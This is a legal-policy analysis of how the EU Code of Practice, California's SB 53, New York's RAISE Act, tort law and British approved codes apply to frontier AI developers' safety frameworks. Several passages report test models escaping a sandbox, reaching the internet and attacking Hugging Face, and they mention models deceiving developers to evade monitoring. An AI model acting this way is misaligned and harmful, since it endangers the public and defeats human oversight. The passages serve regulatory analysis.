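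The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

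Article 56 provides for codes that explain how to meet both sets of duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting and can invite providers to take part. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to impose its own "common rules" if no adequate code was finished by 2 August 2025, which gave developers a good reason to help write one they could accept.

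### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

The phrase "presumption of conformity" comes from EU product law. A European standards body writes a technical standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. If a manufacturer follows that standard, the authorities must presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

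Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Article 53 makes the same distinction. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so the Code may remain the main way to demonstrate compliance for some time.

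Two later texts support the same conclusion. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, includes a recital stating that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital cannot override an article, but this one is consistent with Article 55, so the commentators' view is very hard to defend.

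The Code does contain one presumption of its own. A signatory that assigns responsibility for risk in a specified way, for example by giving oversight to a board committee, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure on allocating responsibilities. But this presumption covers only that measure of the Code, and the Commission can still ask whether the company has complied with the Act.

Suppose a developer adopts every security measure in the Code and someone still steals its model. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity before finding the security inadequate. Under the Code, the developer can cite the measures it took, and the Commission weighs them with the other evidence. This is much closer to the position of a British firm that has followed an approved code.

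### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Before the Omnibus, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what that meant. On one reading, the code would have become the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it, which would have made it almost a regulation.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, removed this power six days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. EU legislators reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval of this kind. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must publish its assessment and monitor how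 well the code works.

Article 55(2) still requires providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate compliance another way, but the amended Article 56(6) no longer mentions approval. A company that refused to sign might therefore argue that no approved code exists. The argument would probably fail, because the Omnibus recital says providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites "Article 54(2)", apparently in error for Article 55(2).) Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help the company much, since the company would still have to meet the duties themselves.

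The Omnibus kept the Commission's power to impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission could arguably use this power if the Code became badly out of date, but the provision was written mainly for the 2025 deadline and its wording is unclear on this point.

### Who wrote it

In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing untested rules on the most general models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the final text.

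The AI Office asked for participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 responses to an accompanying consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting that September. The Office appointed unpaid independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on different aspects of systemic risk. Most of the chairs were AI governance researchers or computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio.

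The chairs wrote the text themselves. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which added to complaints about industry influence. But unlike a European standards body, the chairs did not need a consensus, so they could keep a measure that many participants disliked.

The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. On 1 August, one day before the duties took effect, the Commission published its opinion that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as reported in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

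The whole process took about a year. HSE took longer just to revise L24, its existing workplace code, in 2012 and 2013. A statutory deadline and the threat of common rules probably explain much of the AI Office's speed.

### How a company's framework becomes a regulator's document

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. Under the safety chapter, each developer still writes its own safety framework, but the framework has to cover certain subjects, and the developer has to apply it to each model and send the results to the AI Office.

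| Step | What the developer does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sets risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and who is responsible | An unredacted copy within five business days of its adoption |
| Risk identification | Considers four named risks and looks for others | An account of how the developer looked and what it found |
| Analysis | Tests the model, works out how harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test |
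| Acceptance decision | Goes ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Safeguards | Protects against misuse, dangerous behaviour and theft of the model | A description of the safeguards and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Model Report | Brings this material together before release | The report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
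| Incident reporting | Tracks and investigates serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days |
| Updates | Reviews the framework at least yearly and revises reports when the risk changes | New versions, with a log of what changed and why |

Developers choose their own risk tiers, which are much like the capability thresholds in their voluntary frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached.

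The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. A signatory must set tiers for all four. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the framework it gives the AI Office must include one. The Code therefore fills gaps in companies' policies, although two companies can still set very different thresholds.

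For the analysis, Samwald and colleagues' code requires testing that is at least "state of the art" and includes open-ended attempts to find unexpected behaviour. The Model Report must attach any available reports from outside evaluators who took part, or explain why there were none. After release, the developer normally has to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or, except in unusual cases, delay their findings for more than 30 business days. A regulator can therefore compare the developer's results with those of outside evaluators.

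The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, a weakness that also affected OpenAI's rule on releasing models. But under the Code it has to defend the decision to the AI Office and allow a safety margin for errors, such as tests that missed some of what a model could do. OpenAI's Model Report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have to explain why the risk of cyberattacks that remained after its safeguards was acceptable. The AI Office could disagree and require more.

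The rules on security are more concrete. The attackers that developers must protect their models against include a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. A developer can replace many of the listed security measures with its own if the replacements achieve the same stated objectives. This resembles Queensland's comply-or-match rule, and it is workable because the drafters stated what each measure is for. The security commitment does not apply to models weaker than one that anybody can already download.

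Developers must also keep their Model Reports up to date. If a developer gives an existing model the ability to operate laboratory robots, for example, and this materially undermines the original justification, the developer must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Even without such a change, it generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

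The time limit for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period begins when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

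A British court could apply the deadlines and the list of contents without much trouble. The substantive rules would be harder to apply, because they often require developers to do only what is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That wording suits a regulator whose technical staff can question a company for months much better than it suits a jury deciding whether a developer departed from a code. Britain could therefore borrow the structure of the safety chapter but would have to make its wording more precise.

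### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the code. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter, but companies can withdraw at any time. Who signed matters more than how many did, because the safety chapter concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models.

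Meta refused to sign the Code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint resembles HSE's worry about using codes to add duties indirectly. It has less force against a voluntary code than against a binding one, though the Code can still affect a company that does not sign.

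Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright provisions as overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

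### What a company gains by signing

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator, as the European Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* also said that if a company could not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up.

Companies that do not sign the Code must tell the AI Office what measures they use and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how the companies work.

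The gap analysis gives the Code influence over Meta even though Meta refused to sign it. Meta can use a different method, but if the AI Office compares that method with the Code, Meta will have to justify each important difference. This requirement is the part of the EU system most like section 17, and it applies even to a company that nobody suspects of breaking the law.

Signing the Code can also lead to a lower fine if the company carries out its commitments, because the Commission can treat them as a mitigating factor when it sets the amount. The Act sets no fixed reduction. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million.

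### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now demand information, test models, require a company to reduce a risk, issue fines, and restrict or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks its powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in August 2027.

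The AI Office began cautiously. During the first year, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how the developers assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and says they will continue and perhaps intensify. The Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

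It has also set up some of what it needs for enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another through which businesses that build on a developer's model can report a breach. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The announcement mentioned no investigation or fine against a model developer.

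Starting with dialogue is reasonable when the rules are new and the regulator is still learning what good practice looks like, but it may lead developers to expect nothing stricter. Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough people who can find flaws in long Model Reports. In 2025, the experts who drafted the safety chapter thought it had too few and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

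### The EU Code and section 17 compared

| Point | British approved code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it status | HSE, with a minister's consent | The Commission, after considering the AI Board's opinion |
| Which firms it affects | Every firm with a duty the code covers | Mainly signatories, though others must justify their alternatives |
| Effect of following it | Strong evidence of compliance | A recognised means of demonstrating compliance, but not conclusive |
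| Effect of departing from it | The firm must prove in a criminal trial that it complied another way | The company must show the Commission an adequate alternative |
| When the firm must explain itself | After the prosecution proves a departure from the code | As soon as the duties apply |
| Who decides | A criminal court | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Main penalty | A criminal conviction | A fine, or limits on selling the model |
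| Effect of a revision | The new text applies to every firm the code covers | Signatories choose whether to sign the new text |

The two systems put pressure on companies at different times. Section 17 reverses the burden of proof, but only once a case reaches court. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. A departure from the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act, and the Commission would still have to establish a breach of Article 55 before fining a company for one. However, the Commission can ask for the company's explanation before anything has gone wrong.

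In the laboratory robots example, if a signatory released the upgrade without repeating its tests for biological weapons risks, the AI Office could notice that no updated Model Report had arrived, ask why, and test the model itself. Meta would not owe an updated report under the Code, but it would have to explain how it had assessed the new danger. Section 17 would give a British prosecutor with an approved code the stronger position at trial. But the trial might come years after the release, and if no regulator received regular reports, people outside the company might not know about the missing tests.

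Updates to the EU Code also carry less weight than updates to an approved code would. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to sign the updated text. A developer that disliked a new safeguard could decline and try to persuade the Office that its existing methods were adequate. If HSE revised an approved code in the same way, the new text would count against the developer in court from the day the approval took effect, whether or not the developer had agreed to it.

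## What weight do American laws give developers' safety frameworks?

California requires each large AI developer to publish a safety framework, and the state can sue a developer that fails to follow its own. The law sets no common standard of safety, so developers that promise more can face more legal risk. New York will have a similar law from 1 January 2027. American courts can also treat safety practices as evidence in ordinary negligence claims, and several proposals would protect certified developers from those claims.

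### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

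A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

- using recognised standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds
- applying safeguards
- reviewing those safeguards before release
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased models
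- responding to incidents
- governing the process internally
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The law does not set a standard for how good the approach has to be. A developer would meet the requirement to describe its approach by writing that it will use outside assessors whenever it sees fit.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

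The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with these duties.

| Point | SB 53 framework | British approved code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it says | The developer | HSE, with a minister's consent |
| Who can weaken it | The developer, if it publishes its reasons | HSE, after consultation and with consent |
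| Effect of departing from it | A violation in itself | The firm must prove in a criminal trial that it complied another way |
| Effect of following a weak text | The developer has kept to its framework | The firm has strong evidence of compliance |

SB 53 is stricter than section 17 in one respect, because it gives a developer no express defence for using an equally good alternative. A developer that replaced a promised test with a better one but forgot to update its framework would apparently still be in breach.

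The law does reverse the burden of proof for whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, which a British firm must meet under section 17.

### When federal rules can stand in for California's

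One provision of SB 53 works a little like an approved code. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated document, the state treats it as complying with California's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If it fails to follow the document, it breaks California law. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own could therefore bind a developer that chose to follow it.

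OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The legislature instead accepted federal substitutes only for incident reporting, so a developer cannot use them to avoid publishing or following a framework.

### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a general duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations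 "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It no longer appears to include the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The most important remaining difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act. It might use them to specify what a framework has to contain, which would bring New York closer to a common code. New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul's announcement of the deal put at 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, the same as in California, though other summaries give a higher figure.

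The federal government could still displace both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft federal bill in June 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed one.

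OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for Congress to create a national framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" among the state laws. If Congress copied SB 53's central duty, developers across the country would have to follow safety frameworks they had written themselves.

### The first disputes

The first public test of SB 53 came a month after it took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

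OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for the ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant, but the public mainly needed to know whether the model was safe. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether a California court would read a safety framework that way. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty seems to have followed.

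The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by models that OpenAI was still testing, did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 generally defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

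In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The legislative session was almost over, and the change does not appear to have passed.

California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal claim that lets a state act against conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) does not mention SB 53 in its account of the complaint, but it does report an allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted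 messages. The court has yet to rule on any of these allegations. Still, the state's biggest case against a frontier developer seems to rest on broad duties that long predate safety frameworks.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two developers each test a model for biological weapons risks every two months. One promised in its framework to test monthly, and the other promised to test "as appropriate". After a year, the first has missed six tests. If a court treated each missed test as a separate violation, the developer could owe up to $6 million. The second would owe nothing, although it ran the same tests. A lawyer for the first developer would probably advise it to change the promise, and under SB 53 it could do so without anyone's permission.

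Under an approved code, by contrast, a court would judge both developers against the same text, and rewriting their own policies would not help either of them.

The frameworks published since SB 53 passed offer some evidence that developers respond to this incentive. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its main Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations". OpenAI identifies the new document as its framework under SB 53 and says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

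The split matters because SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI can now argue that its framework is the new document, and that breaching the Preparedness Framework does not in itself violate the law. The Attorney General could reply that, according to the new document, the two together describe OpenAI's practices. The ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk should cover both documents, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

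Much of the new framework is loosely worded. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and applies "appropriate" safeguards. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document has no express rule on halting development of a Critical model, though it lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes work on that risk as exploratory.

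However, some of its statements are specific enough to test. The document says that models run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with restricted outgoing connections "by default". Two months later, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox and reached the open internet. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI had not done what it said. OpenAI might answer that a flawed sandbox still counts as a sandbox, or that a default allows exceptions.

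OpenAI says it has two documents because the laws define risks differently from its own policy and use computing thresholds that its policy does not. That reason is plausible, so the new framework does not prove that SB 53 made OpenAI promise less. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold. Laws can evidently make developers discuss more subjects, even if the developers still choose how firmly to commit themselves.

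Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in late February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, is weaker evidence. Anthropic blamed competition, and its revised policy also added commitments to outside review. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer of Anthropic's size probably has more to fear from lost customers and private lawsuits than from the law.

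Supporters of SB 53 would say that its main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law lets companies design their own practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform later policy. That is a reasonable aim when nobody is sure which precautions work. But if the incentive leads developers to write vaguer frameworks, the government will learn less from them, making the law less useful even as a source of information. The report says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and requiring more detail could reduce the problem.

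### Industry custom in negligence law

SB 53 leaves existing legal claims intact, so people harmed by a model can still sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In deciding this, a court would consider what other developers do, but that evidence is not conclusive.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed storm warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution, so "courts must in the end say what is required."

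The same judge later set out a rough formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The machine guard in the earlier example would cost £45,000 and prevent £20,000 of expected harm, so a firm could refuse to buy it under this formula, although HSE's rule of thumb would require the firm to do so.

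In AI cases, industry custom can help either side. A developer that tested for the same dangers as its rivals would have good evidence that it was careful. A claimant could cite the same custom against a developer that skipped a test its rivals ran. In a 2024 RAND report on liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argued that developers that do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability.

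*The T.J. Hooper* goes further, because it allows a claimant to rely on a precaution that hardly anyone has adopted. OpenAI now monitors every token during some of its training, which uses about 20% more computing. Someone harmed by another company's model could cite this to show that such monitoring was available and affordable. HSE is more cautious, since it evaluates a precaution before treating it as the legal standard. American law can therefore respond faster to a new safeguard, but developers may not find out what the law required until after a disaster.

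Claimants could also use a developer's own framework against it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private suit in San Francisco, includes a claim of "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A claimant might argue that a published promise to monitor for dangerous use was such an undertaking, but would probably have to show that people relied on the promise or that the developer's carelessness increased the danger.

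Another California rule comes close to section 17. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a sensible person would have. Because a developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, an injured person might invoke this rule against a developer that did not run a test it had promised. No court seems to have decided whether the rule applies in such a case. If courts accepted the argument, developers would have another reason to promise less.

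But negligence law may do little about the worst risks. Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a developer could take every precaution a court would expect and still leave a great deal of risk. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. A catastrophe might also cost more than any developer could pay, so he proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Under his approach, a developer could not escape liability by citing a safety framework, its own or anyone else's.

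### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

Other proposals would instead reward developers for meeting an outside body's standards. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private organisations to write standards and audit the developers that choose to join. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

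Developers have a strong reason to join Ball's scheme, because misuse by customers could lead to enormous claims against them. The scheme probably would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack did not involve misuse by a customer.

California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed a similar bargain. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described civil immunity as the reward for certification. According to Pillsbury, the immunity would not have covered intentional misconduct.

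A later version offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption would have added little to a developer's legal protection, because a person suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, but certification would still have impressed a jury.

The main objection to the original bargain is that it would reduce the pressure on developers to be careful and leave injured people without compensation. It would also prevent courts from finding, as Judge Hand did, that a whole industry's standards were too low, since a certified developer would be protected from liability even then. Safe harbours in workplace law have the same problem, but it would be worse here because a private body would set the standard. If certifiers competed for developers' business, some might lower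 their requirements to attract it.

The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for encouraging voluntary cooperation but warned legislators against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should certify good faith.

SB 813 became law in September 2026, and its official summary mentions no protection from lawsuits. The law requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* called them "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it. Without legal protection, developers will need another reason to pay for an audit,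 such as demand from customers or insurers.

California is the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Independent audits could eventually provide the evidence that most disputes about frameworks lack. An auditor's report might also become evidence of industry custom, which would give developers some protection in court without a safe harbour.

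### Federal influence without a published code

The federal government has influenced developers without writing a code. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

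This gives the government more immediate power than SB 53 or section 17, because it can keep a model off the market before anyone proves a breach. It also gives developers much less certainty. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A developer that departs from an approved code can at least read the code and try to prove that its own method was good enough.

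## What would Britain need before it could approve a code for frontier AI?

Britain would need a general duty on developers that covers models made abroad, and a regulator able to enforce it. The 1974 Act already covers some of what developers do inside Britain, so HSE could in theory approve a narrow code without new legislation. But that code would not cover most frontier development. Two parliamentary committees called for new laws in autumn 2026, but ministers would rather pursue an international agreement.

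### Does the 1974 Act already cover developers?

The wording of section 3, the duty to people outside the firm, does not limit it to physical processes. HSE takes a similar view of AI in workplaces, where it considers that the law applies "regardless of the technology being used".

Suppose a developer's London laboratory gives an experimental model poorly controlled access to the internet, and the model could disrupt a hospital's computers. The patients do not work for the developer, but its business puts them at risk, which is the kind of danger section 3 addresses. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a case about legionella in a museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger, not that any bacteria had escaped. Lord Hope later said in *Chargot* that the law is concerned with material risks, not trivial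 or fanciful ones. A developer would probably argue that the danger from its model was fanciful, and no court appears to have decided how section 3 applies to a frontier model.

Section 3 also covers only health and safety. A cyberattack that emptied thousands of bank accounts would fall outside it unless it also put people in physical danger. California's law and OpenAI's framework both cover very large financial losses.

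Section 6, the duty on suppliers, is less useful still. The government said in 2018 that this duty applies to AI software, but a minister's answer does not bind a court. The Act defines an article for use at work as machinery, equipment or appliances, or a component of them. A court would probably accept that the software steering a warehouse robot is a component, but a chatbot that an office subscribes to is a harder case. Section 6 also protects people only while somebody at work is setting up, using, cleaning or maintaining the article. It would not cover models that the developer has not yet supplied to anyone, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

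In the statement of its AI remit, HSE mentions workplaces, the products used in them and its role in protecting "people and places". That last phrase is broad, but the work HSE lists includes technical standards and a trial of safety technology in construction, not tests of frontier models. HSE may not even be the inspector, because local councils enforce the 1974 Act in most offices. A developer's London office could well fall to a council's environmental health officers, who are unlikely to know what to ask about a dangerous model.

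The larger obstacle is that most developers work abroad. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes most leading models as coming from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. That is broadly right, although section 3 applies to what an employer does in Great Britain, whoever owns it. It could therefore cover work at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and at the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. But if staff in California train a model and decide to release it, a British prosecutor would have great difficulty bringing that decision under section 3, even if the people at risk were in Britain.

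Ministers can extend the 1974 Act beyond Great Britain by order, and have done so for offshore oil platforms and wind farms. Inspectors can get to an oil platform, but they would need American cooperation to enter an office in San Francisco.

A code under section 3 would therefore miss developers' overseas teams, and a company that disliked it could move the work abroad.

### The parts of a new scheme

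| Part | What Britain has now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Sections 3 and 6 of the 1974 Act, for some risks | A duty on developers to protect the public from severe harm, including harm from models supplied from abroad |
| Regulator | HSE can approve codes and prosecute; AISI can test models | A body with both the powers and the expertise |
| Access to models | Voluntary arrangements between AISI and developers | A legal power to demand access, including before release |
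| Consultation rules | Section 16, for codes under the 1974 Act | Equivalent rules for the AI regulator |
| Evidential clause | Section 17, for codes under the 1974 Act | A clause giving AI codes a defined effect in court |

The consultation rules and the evidential clause would be the easiest parts to write, because Parliament could copy sections 16 and 17 with few changes or give the code one of the other legal effects that codes have elsewhere.

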